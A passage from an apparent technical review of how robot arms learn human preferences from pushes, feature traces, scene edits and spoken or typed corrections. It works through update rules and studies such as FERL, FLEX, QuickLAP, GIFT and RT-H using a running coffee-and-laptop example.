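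The researchers tested how much these shortcuts worsen performance on a problem small enough to solve more fully, with a robot moving in a plane and only two possible values of θ. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the fuller solution, which still separated planning from learning, had a normalised regret of 0.55, and the fast method had 0.62. The researchers call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and an arm that doesn't learn, but a two-value problem is little guide to how the difference grows with more features.

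After each update, the software replans the path from the original starting point, not from wherever the person has pushed the arm. If it replanned from the arm's current position, the spring would always be at rest and the person would feel no resistance. The person can tell from the resistance where the new path would take the arm, and so whether it needs another push.

### One weight or all of them

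A push on a jointed arm rarely changes only one thing. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and that the person could have intended any of these changes.

Suppose the owner wants the arm to carry the cup closer to the table and doesn't care how close it comes to people. The true weights on closeness to the table and to the person are (0.5, 0), and the robot starts with (0, 0). The owner pushes down on the arm and, because they are sitting next to it, also pulls it slightly towards themselves. The push raises the table total by 0.4 and the person total by 0.2. With α = 0.5, the rule above gives new weights of (0.2, 0.1). The table weight has moved towards its true value, but the person weight has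 moved away from 0, so the next plan will bring the cup closer to the owner's lap and the owner will have to push the arm away.

The rule that changes every weight is called *all-at-once* learning. Losey and colleagues also tried *one-at-a-time* learning, which assumes that each push is about a single feature and changes only the weight of the feature whose total changed most. In the example, it gives (0.2, 0). The next push can still change a different weight. The designer has to scale the features before they are compared, because otherwise a feature measured in millimetres would seem to change more than one measured in metres just because of its units.

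One-at-a-time learning can also pick the wrong feature. If the owner had pulled the arm in more than they pushed it down, so that the totals rose by 0.2 for the table and 0.4 for the person, the weights would be (0, 0.2), and the software would have learned only from the accidental pull. All-at-once learning would at least have moved the table weight to 0.1.

In simulation, the researchers used the same true weights of (0.5, 0). When the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, the two rules behaved identically. The researchers then made the person's corrections noisy, with a tendency to pull the cup towards their own body. Over 100 runs, this person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. Most of the extra corrections undid what the all-at-once robot had learned by accident early in the task.

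### Two studies with people

For the first user study, Losey and colleagues recruited ten people with technical backgrounds at the University of California, Berkeley. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup and made one mistake in each task: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over a laptop. Each person corrected the arm in every task, twice when it learned from the corrections and twice when it used only impedance control. The software had one adjustable weight per task, so there was no need to choose between the two update rules.

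People pushed the learning arm with less force and for less time, and its paths came closer to the desired ones. All three differences were highly significant. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well the arm understood what they wanted at an average of 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without. Ratings of how little correction it needed and how well it collaborated rose by similar amounts.

Participants found the learning arm's response no easier to predict than that of the arm that always sprang back. One said that if they pushed hard enough, the arm sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode" and then did the task correctly. Something similar happens in the laptop example, where the first push has no visible effect on the plan and the second sends the arm round the desk. A person who can't see the weights can't tell how close the arm is to switching.

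The second study compared the two update rules with twelve new participants, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task, the arm carried a cup at the right angle but too high above the table. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong. The researchers told participants which rule the arm was using and how that rule worked, but not how to push.

When both features were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights closer to the true ones than all-at-once learning did. In both tasks it also made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes. When only the height was wrong, one-at-a-time learning was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height significantly less well. A possible reason is that the rule updated only the angle whenever a push happened to change the angle more than the height.

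Although the robot learned better with one rule, the two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or in the overall regret of the paths the arm actually followed. Participants also did not feel they had taught the robot more successfully with one rule than with the other.

In both studies, the researchers decided what the participants should want, because they could not measure regret against an unknown preference. They showed each person the arm's original path and the desired one before the task, and in the first study they asked for as little interaction as possible. The results therefore show that technically minded people can communicate a known path by pushing the arm. People at home may have only a vague idea of the path they want, or may discover what they dislike by watching the arm move. The robots also had two or three features, all easy to see,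 such as the height of a cup. Losey and colleagues expect real tasks to involve more features, including some that users would not find intuitive.

### Pushes that belong together

Both update rules treat each push as separate evidence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, studied a task in which this leads to a wrong inference. Two robot arms hold a full grocery bag between them and are about to put it down on a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag in a dry spot, without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry spot brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag. Pushing the second arm in the same direction restores the bag's shape. Software that interprets the first push by itself infers that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag.

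Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate θ:

D = Σ α^(K−i) R(ξ_i, θ) − γ Σ ‖a_i‖²

The first sum adds up the reward of the bent path after each push. Here α is a discount that makes earlier paths count for less, not the learning rate. The second sum subtracts the effort of the pushes, where a_i is the force of push i and γ (gamma) sets how heavily effort counts. The first sum includes the intermediate paths on the assumption that people won't crush the groceries halfway through just to avoid a push.

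The software then compares D with the best score that any sequence of K pushes could have earned under the same θ. Suppose that, if only the destination mattered, the observed pushes would score 9 and the best possible pair would score 10. If the bag's shape mattered too, the observed pushes would score 7.9 and the best possible pair would score 8. The observed pushes score higher under the first hypothesis, but the second push was partly wasted under it, since the person could have scored one point more. Starting from even odds, the software weights the two hypotheses by exp(9 − 10) and exp(7.9 − 8), which gives a 71% probability that the bag's shape matters.

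Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow because the software has to search over both when and how to push. Li and colleagues ran this search before the task for a set of candidate weights and stored the results, so the robot only had to score the actual pushes while it worked. The stored results are valid only for one starting plan and one set of candidate weights.

Nine people corrected the two arms in five trials each. Learning from the sequence of pushes identified the correct set of weights, out of three candidates, in 82% of trials. Comparing only the first and last paths identified it in 53%, and treating the pushes as independent in 31%, no better than guessing. In an online version with 15 people and simulated robots, comparing only the first and last paths did about as well as using the full sequence when there was one robot, but worse when there were two. With one robot, people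 could usually fix everything by the end, so the final path contained all the information. Again, the researchers assigned the preferences.

### Making the rule tolerate clumsy pushes

Even a single push in the right direction can do harm if it is too strong. Suppose the true table weight is 0.5 and the current estimate is 0. A push that raises the estimate to 1.2 leaves it further from the true weight than before. The person then has to push the other way and may overdo that too, in which case the arm alternates between two kinds of wrong behaviour.

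Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, treat this as a stability problem of the kind control engineers solve for aircraft and motors. They work out which pushes bring the estimate closer to the true weights. If e is the current error, θ\* − θ, and u is the change that a push makes to the weights, the error shrinks when

‖u‖² − 2 e · u < 0

For the shove above, this is 1.44 − 1.2 = 0.24, so the error grows. For the earlier push that changed the weights by (0.2, 0.1) when the error was (0.5, 0), it is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so that update improved the estimate overall even though it contained a mistake. The one-at-a-time version gives 0.04 − 0.2 = −0.16, only slightly better.

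Mehta and colleagues then change the learning rule so that more pushes meet the condition. Their system, StROL, uses a neural network to add a correction to the usual update. They train the network before deployment on simulated people who push imperfectly, which requires guessing what people are likely to want and how they err. If most people either want the cup kept well away from a water pitcher or don't care about the pitcher at all, the network learns to shift the update from an ambiguous push towards one of those two preferences.

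Twelve people at Virginia Tech taught a robot arm three ways of carrying a cup with each of three methods: StROL, one-at-a-time learning, and a method that ignores any push its features can't explain. They spent less time correcting the arm with StROL and rated it more intuitive, and the learned behaviour had lower regret. With the other two methods, some participants pushed for a long time without success, and some gave up after a few corrections. The researchers again showed participants the path to teach, and the arm retained nothing between trials.

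StROL's advantage depends on how well the designer guesses people's preferences. In simulations with people whose preferences fell outside the expected range, it did no better than the other methods. An owner with unusual preferences may even have to counteract the network's correction, so Mehta and colleagues cap it at the size of the original update. The method therefore brings back some design in advance, because the user still teaches the robot by pushing but the designer has decided which preferences are easiest to teach.

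### When people push and when they don't

All of these methods rest on assumptions about human behaviour that researchers had rarely tested. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, 64 times each. Without intervention, the arm would succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants could grab the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

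People failed to correct only 3% of the good arm's mistakes, compared with 11% of the bad arm's. The researchers had expected the reverse, thinking people would trust the better arm more. People also interrupted 10% of the good arm's successful placements, compared with 2% of the bad arm's. They stepped in earlier with the good arm too, typically with about 15% of its path still to go, compared with less than 5% for the bad arm, though this difference disappeared when the arm's motion disguised its destination. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

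Software that took the lack of a push as approval would have learned to treat about one in nine of the bad arm's mistakes as correct, and this was the arm that most needed teaching. An unnecessary push does less damage, since the person still guides the arm to the right hole. The study also offers some support for the effort term in the models above. People who pushed harder or longer tended to place the shape more precisely, but the correlation was weak.

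The timing of a push could itself be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same kind of task. They used seven measures of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the right hole and how smoothly it was moving, to train a neural network to predict when a person would step in. It predicted better than the same network given only a noisily rational score. That score depended only on path length, so the comparison shows that people react to more than inefficiency, but it doesn't rule out a noisily rational model with a richer reward.

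Early estimates of where the person wanted the shape to go were better when they used the timing of the correction as well as where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of the first tug. An arm using such an estimate might start helping before the person finished the correction. The benefit disappeared when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the path, which were common. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper almost exactly at the goal.

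*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, November 2026) turned what happened before and after a push into comparisons that software can learn from. What the person did after grabbing the arm should score higher than what the arm was about to do, and each moment leading up to the push should score lower than the one before. Neither comparison assumes that the correction was ideal. In tests on 876 corrections from the 120-person data, the comparisons from after the push were especially good for working out the goal. Those from before it were best for predicting when a push was coming, with an average error of about one second. Keeping a separate score for each kind of comparison worked well on both problems, including for people whose corrections the software had never seen.

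This finding fits poorly with the 2025 experiment, after which the researchers recommended giving less weight to what a robot that performs poorly does before a push, because people tolerate its errors for longer. A score that falls steadily towards the push would be wrong for a person who noticed the mistake early and waited. The newer analysis did not test whether the approach works equally well for good and bad arms.

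Most of these methods use a weighted sum, but Wang also found that a score computed as a weighted sum of the motion features identified goals far less accurately than one computed by a small neural network. Using a network would make the simple update rule harder to apply, because the rule relies on the reward being a sum of weights times totals. These analyses of timing have used only recorded data, and no robot has yet used them to change its behaviour while a person was pushing it.

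### Pushing a robot that has no weights

Policies trained on recordings, such as VLAs, have no θ for a push to update. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a system built at Stanford, learns from pushes differently. The trained policy keeps running while a person holds a handle on the end of the arm and pushes the arm off course where necessary. The arm's simulated spring is fairly stiff, at about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons moves the arm by about a centimetre. The person can feel where the policy is steering the arm and adds only a small adjustment. If the person took full control instead, the force on whatever the arm was holding could jump at the switch.

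The system records how far each push moved the arm from the policy's command, along with the contact forces. After a batch of such episodes, the researchers train a second, much smaller network to reproduce the adjustments, without changing the original policy. When the robot next does the task, the original policy plans its movements once a second, and the small network adjusts them 50 times a second and sets how hard the arm should press. The training data also include stretches in which the person did not push, marked as needing no adjustment, so that the network learns when not to intervene. Training gives more weight to the moments just after a push starts, since they show where the policy was failing.

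Xu and colleagues tested the system on two tasks that depend on touch: tipping books upright on a shelf and fitting a thin belt round two pulleys. Each original policy had learned from 150 demonstrations. With 50 episodes of corrections, the system raised the policies' success rates by more than 50%. It also did better than either retraining the whole policy or adjusting it with the new data.

Unlike a weight that the software resets after each trip, these adjustments last as long as the small network stays in use, but they take effect later. If an owner pushed such an arm round the laptop, the arm would only yield on that trip, and the owner would have to wait for the next round of training to see whether it had learned anything.

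## Teaching the robot what it failed to consider

The update rule for pushes can only change the weights of features the software already has. Suppose the coffee arm's only feature is the number of time steps, with a weight of −1, and the owner pushes the cup round the laptop, so that the path takes 13 steps instead of 10. With the same learning rate as before, 0.5, the weight on time rises by 1.5 to +0.5, and longer deliveries now score higher. On this desk, the new weight correctly ranks the 14-step detour above the direct path, by 7 to 5. But a hundred-step tour of the room scores 50, and the arm will also take needlessly long paths on desks that have no laptop.

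*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows a real robot arm learning the wrong lesson from a correction. The software accounted for a cup's distance from the table but not its angle. When a person pushed the arm to turn the cup upright, the pushes also changed the cup's distance from the table. The software therefore adjusted the weight on that distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

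### Noticing that a feature is missing

Engineers usually set β, the reliability number in the noisily rational model, in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the software estimate it together with the weights. The estimate is high if some set of weights makes the person's action look sensible, and low if the action looks like a poor choice under every set. A likely reason for a low estimate is that the person cares about something the software doesn't take into account.

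For complete demonstrations, the software can afford to try everything. In the experiments it combined 19 sets of weights with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 other trajectories. That is too slow while someone is holding the arm. For pushes, the software instead compares the actual push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

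β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here λ is the penalty for effort, as before, and k is the number of dimensions in which people can push. Take k = 3 and λ = 0.1, and suppose the software counts only the cup's height. An owner who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down with 10 newtons, when 9.5 would have lowered it as far. The estimate is about 1.5. An owner who wants the cup away from the laptop pushes mostly sideways with 10 newtons, and the cup also sinks as far as 2 newtons straight down would have lowered it. The estimate is about 0.16. The second push used much more force than lowering the cup required, so it probably had some other purpose.

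The raw number means little by itself. The researchers calibrated it on recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct. From this the software works out p, the probability that a push concerns a feature it has, and scales the update accordingly:

θ ← θ + αp(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

When p is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and when p is 0, the weights don't change. In that case the robot still fails to do what the owner wanted, but it doesn't learn something false. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone could instead stop and ask for clarification, but they did not test this.

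They did test the scaled update, with another 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Participants corrected the height or angle of a cup, and in half the tasks the software lacked the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, the scaled update led to significantly lower regret than the ordinary one. When the software had the feature, the two updates performed about the same. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update.

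The detector fails when a known feature happens to fit the person's behaviour. In one experiment, 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their own bodies, a feature the software did not consider. Some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, a feature it did consider, and from one such path the software confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence was correctly low for the paths that did not avoid the laptop. More varied evidence helps, but a richer set of features makes the problem worse, because some combination of them will explain almost any single push. Low confidence can also mean that the software's model of people is wrong. When asked to keep a cup close to the table, most participants lowered it gradually, whereas the mathematically best path drops straight to the tabletop and stays there, so single demonstrations of this kind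 looked like noise to the software.

### Showing the feature with the arm

Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, it still has to learn that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents FERL, a method in which the robot requests lessons about the missing feature when the estimate of β falls below a threshold. The person gives *feature traces* by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner starts with the gripper directly above the laptop and draws it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this at other heights and in other directions.

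A small neural network, φ, learns from the traces to turn the robot's raw readings, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, into a number between 0 and 1. Nobody has to say what the number should be at each point. The network learns from the order of the points instead. For two points s and s′, it gives the probability that the feature is stronger at s as

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

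Training adjusts the network until it tends to rate earlier points on each trace as stronger than later ones. Because the model is probabilistic, a brief wobble of the hand back towards the laptop does little harm. Training also treats all the starting points as equally strong and all the end points as equally weak, which puts the traces on a common scale. A trace in the experiments had 39 points on average, which gives 741 pairs. Ten such traces, plus the comparisons among their starts and ends, give 7,500 training examples.

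The software then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the unexplained push. That push reduced closeness to the laptop, so the ordinary update now makes the new weight negative, and the arm replans its route.

A more common approach is to train a network to infer the entire reward from demonstrations of the whole task. The network has to learn both what matters and how much it matters, and good demonstrations seldom pass through bad places such as the air above a laptop. On three tasks with one missing feature each, FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than those learned from demonstrations at every amount of data, although each demonstration contained more points than a trace.

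Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were far closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Bobu and colleagues combined them with an expert's pushes, and the resulting rewards were still better than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm. However, the researchers had told participants which feature to teach. An owner who has just shoved the arm on impulse may not know how to express the reason as a trace, and it is hard to say where a trace should start for something as vague as comfort.

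People can also use traces before the robot begins work. *FERL*'s longer journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), includes a setting in which a person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the whole task so the robot can learn how to combine the features. In either case, the raw readings limit what a network can learn. If they don't include the laptop's position, the network can at best learn to avoid the part of the desk where the laptop stood during the lesson.

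### Moving the objects instead of the arm

Traces can be as ambiguous as pushes. If a mug is next to the laptop, an owner who moves the gripper away from the laptop also moves it away from the mug, so the network may learn to avoid the laptop, the mug, or both.

FERRET, the system that Ngui and colleagues built to address this, lets the person correct the scene. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Suppose the owner slides the laptop out from under the cup's path and leaves the mug alone. The arm's speed, posture, path length and distance from the mug are unchanged, so only the laptop can explain the edit.

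In the main test, a laptop and a cup started side by side, and only the laptop mattered. The researchers later moved the laptop to check what the software had learned. After training on traces that moved the robot, every version of the software marked the area where both objects had first stood as off limits. After training on traces that moved the laptop, one version came close to the true feature. That version describes each object by its type, its attributes and its position relative to the gripper, so sliding the laptop to the left has the same effect on its inputs as moving the gripper to the right. Two versions that used a neural network to work out the relations between objects marked too wide an area as off limits. FERL's original network did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

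Ngui and colleagues also tested a conditional preference: the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They gave traces for the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces for a closed one. FERL learned the same feature for both because its inputs do not record whether a cup is open. This time the two versions that had marked too wide an area did best, with almost no error for the closed cup. The researchers had labelled attributes such as "open", "fragile" and "hot" by hand, so here too someone has to decide in advance which properties the software can take into account.

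The researchers made all of the traces and have not yet run their planned user study. The results show that well-chosen edits carry the right information, but an ordinary owner might choose less carefully and tidy away the mug along with the laptop. Few people would want to rearrange a desk to instruct a robot. Ngui and colleagues have people edit a virtual copy of the scene in a headset, where they can also hold a cup over a laptop without risk. Ngui and colleagues see scene edits as a complement to pushes, because edits that leave the robot's motion unchanged can't show whether someone wants it to move more slowly.

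### Editing the feature list with a sentence

It takes much less effort to mention a laptop than to trace a path away from it ten times. FLEX, the system described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses a language model to turn a typed correction into changes to the feature list. (Other systems, which the next section covers, turn a sentence directly into different actions.) Suppose the arm's list includes closeness to a wooden bowl, which the owner once mentioned by mistake, and the owner now types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three edits:

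- ADD checks whether the list already covers the sentence. It doesn't, so the language model names a new feature, distance from the laptop, and writes a short Python function to compute it.
- GENERALIZE asks what the sentence is for. The model summarises the purpose, which here is to keep liquid off electronics, and widens the laptop feature to cover every object with the label "electronic".
- MASK goes through the features one by one and removes those that don't matter for the task. The bowl goes.

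The order matters because GENERALIZE needs the new feature as input, and MASK must evaluate each feature in its final form. The sentence determines which features count, and FLEX then uses the noisily rational model to set their weights from demonstrations of the preferred route.

After this, the arm will also keep coffee away from a phone that nobody has mentioned. But FLEX can widen a feature only to labels that someone has already attached to the objects. In the simulation, the laptop and the phone are both labelled "electronic" and "metal". If the language model had picked "metal", the arm would have treated the phone correctly but also needlessly avoided a steel spoon.

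The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives on a nine-by-nine grid, where a simulated robot had to avoid things like hot appliances. The first, an earlier system called ALGAE, can only add features. The second starts from an exhaustive list and can only remove them. The third asks the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

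| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Removal only | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| GENERALIZE | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MASK | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

A system that can only add features predictably does badly when a feature needs widening. The comparison with the single rewrite is more informative because that method could have made any of the edits. It scored 0.64 on the simplest case and 0.99 on one that needed both ADD and MASK, so splitting the job into steps mainly improved consistency. Over 105 separate trials of each step, ADD still made the wrong edit 9 times, GENERALIZE 6 times and MASK 4 times. If those errors are independent, about one sentence in six will lead to at least one mistaken edit.

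A second experiment used sequences of five corrections to a simulated arm carrying coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. In the coffee sequence, the user asks the arm to go near the bowl, then to keep coffee off the laptop, and then to forget about the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lies against the laptop. The arm avoids both, which satisfies the user, although the arm's list contains nothing about phones. When the laptop disappears in the fifth stage, the arm carries the coffee over the phone, and the user has to speak up again. An owner who judges the robot by its behaviour can't see that something is missing from its list until the room changes.

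FLEX learned the simulated user's reward after one or two corrections and kept its high score through all five stages. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they accumulated irrelevant features or stayed tied to particular objects. The sequences were designed to require every type of edit at some point, which favours FLEX, though objects do come and go in real homes.

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections through five stages with each of FLEX, ALGAE and the removal-only method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they wanted and for leaving other behaviour alone. They rated it significantly higher than the removal-only method only for understanding. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The study ran in simulation because some of the other methods produced erratic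 arm movements. The researchers assigned the preferences that participants tried to teach. Afterwards, the researchers combined the participants' sentences with an expert's demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. The results therefore show that ordinary sentences can select features, but an expert supplied the evidence for the weights.

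FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which helps with widely shared preferences but fails with unusual ones. If someone says "keep the coffee away from that bowl" because it belonged to a grandparent, the arm may start avoiding all crockery. FLEX also ignores degree, because it takes no information about weights from sentences. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX adds nothing because the list already contains a laptop feature. The owner would have to demonstrate the greater distance.

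### Saying how much

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a sentence with a simultaneous push or turn of a steering wheel, and use both to change the weights. One call to a language model marks which features the sentence concerns. A second call gives each of those features a shift, μ, which says in which direction and how far its weight should move, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The new weight for feature i is

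θᵢ ← θᵢ + (σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

ΔΦᵢ is the change the push made to the feature's total. The uncertainty σᵢ² is small when the language model is confident. Λᵢ is large for features the sentence is not about, so their weights barely change.

Suppose the arm counts closeness to the laptop with a weight of −2, and the owner says "even further away" while making a push that lowers the closeness total by 1. The language model outputs a shift of −3 with a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to σ² of about 0.11. With Λ = 2, the weight drops by about 2.5, to −4.5. If the owner had only said "Careful!", the model might have output a shift of −1 with a confidence of 0.2, or σ² = 4. The weight would then drop by 0.56, only slightly more than the 0.5 that the push alone would have caused. The weight on time, which neither remark concerns, barely changes. With Λ = 200, three extra time steps would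 raise it by about 0.015, instead of the 1.5 that slowed the arm down at the start of this section.

QuickLAP can adjust only features that the designer has already defined, so it would need something like FLEX to supply the laptop feature. The definition of a feature also limits what a larger weight can do. The sample code that FLEX gives its language model ignores objects more than 0.4 metres from the gripper, so no weight on a feature like that would push the cup beyond 0.4 metres.

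Fifteen non-experts used QuickLAP to correct a simulated car with a steering wheel and speech. QuickLAP learned weights closer to the intended ones than a method that used only their steering, and closer than a version that left the steering out of the update. Participants preferred it to both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than the steering-only method, but not significantly easier or more predictable. In simulations with clear sentences, the words alone had been enough. But participants said things like "move to the right lane", which matched no feature, and in those cases the steering helped. The words helped when one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle.

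These tests provide little evidence about degree, because the simulated sentences varied in how vague they were, not in how much change they requested, and the method assumes that the language model's shifts are right on average. Speed is a more immediate problem for the coffee arm. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took about three to six seconds, by which time the cup may already have passed over the laptop.

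### Carrying a preference to new objects

A robot that has learned how to behave around a laptop may still not know what to do with a tablet. Rewards learned from a few demonstrations are especially likely to fail in new situations, because several explanations usually fit the demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) addresses this during training by using a language model to read each demonstration together with its instruction and mark which parts of the scene matter. Training then penalises the reward for responding to the other parts. If the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstration to work out what the person meant.

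*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward unchanged and translates new scenes into familiar ones. Before deployment, a language model compares the person's demonstrations with the robot's default paths in the same scenes and writes down the purpose that explains the difference. If the demonstrations steer cups round laptops, the model should write something like "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot later meets an unfamiliar object, the model decides whether it plays the same role as an object from training. If it does, the reward function scores the scene as if the old object were there, so a tablet is scored as a laptop. Otherwise the object is treated as a distractor, as a notebook would be.

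The purpose of a task affects which objects the robot should treat as alike. In one task, the robot learned to pack a paintbrush. It should treat modelling clay like the paintbrush if the aim is to pack art supplies, but not if the aim is to set aside painting supplies. Software that compares images tends to confuse the brush with a broomstick, and software that compares words confuses it with a toothbrush.

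Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, measuring how often the reward picked the trajectory that a simulated person would prefer. It did about 20% better than the next best method at packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better at carrying a mug and sweeping up round a spill. It also outperformed the same language model without a stated purpose, so including the purpose helped. In both tasks tried on a physical arm, with purposes inferred from demonstrations, the reward also favoured the right unfamiliar objects, such as clay for the art bag and a phone for the drawer of valuables.

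This depends on the language model choosing the right level of generality, and Amin and colleagues found that the level it chooses can vary unpredictably. If the model interprets the detour round the laptop as "avoid this laptop", the tablet could still get wet, but if it settles on "keep liquids away from valuable things", the arm may not put the coffee down on an antique desk. GIFT does not measure its confidence or ask the owner which interpretation is right.

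## Spoken and typed corrections to learned policies

The language systems described so far all work through a reward function. A VLA chooses its actions without one. In symbols, it draws its next actions, a, from

π(a | o, ℓ)

where π (pi) is the policy, o is what the cameras and joint sensors report, and ℓ is the written instruction. If the owner of a VLA-driven coffee arm says "further from the laptop", the software can swap ℓ for a new instruction. Some policies first write themselves a more detailed command, such as "move arm left", and the software can swap that instead. It can also fix part of an action before the policy has finished generating it, or add an offset to the finished action. If the person is already steering with a joystick, the sentence can change what the joystick does.

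### Joysticks and short commands

Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, combined sentences with a joystick in a system called LILAC. It is a form of *shared autonomy*, control that combines the person's input with the robot's own action at each moment. A gripper can move in three directions and turn in three ways, which is too much for a joystick with two axes. LILAC therefore computes

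a = Bz

Here z holds the two joystick readings and a is the six-part movement. B is a table of numbers that a neural network computes from the positions of the robot and the objects and the user's latest sentence. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the gripper towards the book and later towards the shelf. If the book arrives at the shelf crooked, the user says "tilt down a little bit", the network produces a new B, and the stick now turns the gripper. Pressing a button cancels the correction. When the stick is centred, z is zero, so the arm stays still whatever the user has said.

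LILAC learned five desk tasks from 50 demonstrations, plus corrections that took less than two hours to record. Twelve university students tested it against a version without corrections and a policy that acted alone. They grasped objects, moved them and finished tasks significantly more often with LILAC than with either alternative, and preferred it on six of seven measures. But LILAC processes each sentence separately, so it can't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that". Some participants also did most of the task in correction mode, moving the gripper along one axis at a time, and benefited little from what the network had learned.

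Two systems from 2024 let users correct a robot in words instead of with a joystick. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) queries the same large model twice for each decision. Given the camera image and a task such as closing a jar, the model first predicts a short phrase like "move arm forward". It then predicts the action from the image, the task and the phrase. A user who sees the gripper closing too early can type "move arm forward", and the software uses that phrase in place of the model's own. The exact movement still depends on the scene. For example, "move arm left" carries a packet of oatmeal over the bowl when the gripper holds the packet, and brings a lid onto the jar when it holds the lid.

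The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes for each of eight difficult tasks and retrained the model to predict the phrases people had typed. Its average success without help rose from 40% to 63%. When people instead corrected the older RT-2 by remote control for the same number of episodes, its success fell from 25% to 13% after retraining. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that remote control produces movements unlike those in the original training data, whereas a typed phrase leads to a movement the model has already learned. The comparison involved two different models, a single round of corrections and about ten trials per task, so it is weak evidence about learning from takeovers in general, which the next section covers.

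In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) control a two-armed robot with two networks. About every four seconds, the first network takes recent camera images and outputs an instruction in words, which the second turns into arm movements. A user can say "stop" and then give a correction, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which the second network follows instead. The software saves the correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the user's reaction time. The researchers later train the first network on these records and leave the second unchanged.

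They tested the system on packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials for each evaluation. Live corrections raised success rates at the various stages by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot did 15 to 45 points better without live corrections than it had originally, because the first network had begun to issue corrections itself, such as an instruction to open the gripper wider. The people giving corrections had no background in robotics research, but they had also recorded the training demonstrations, so they probably had a good idea of which phrases would work. Even when a person chose the instructions, the robot often failed because the second network couldn't always carry them out.

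### Four kinds of failure

Both 2024 systems can follow corrections because engineers trained them on short commands. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, asked what a sentence could do for an ordinary VLA that runs as a frozen policy. They began by sorting the failures of two such models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated household tasks that neither had practised. For every instruction that a model failed at least once, an annotator identified what had gone wrong:

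| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Asked for the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches for the right object but closes the gripper a few centimetres too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It completes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

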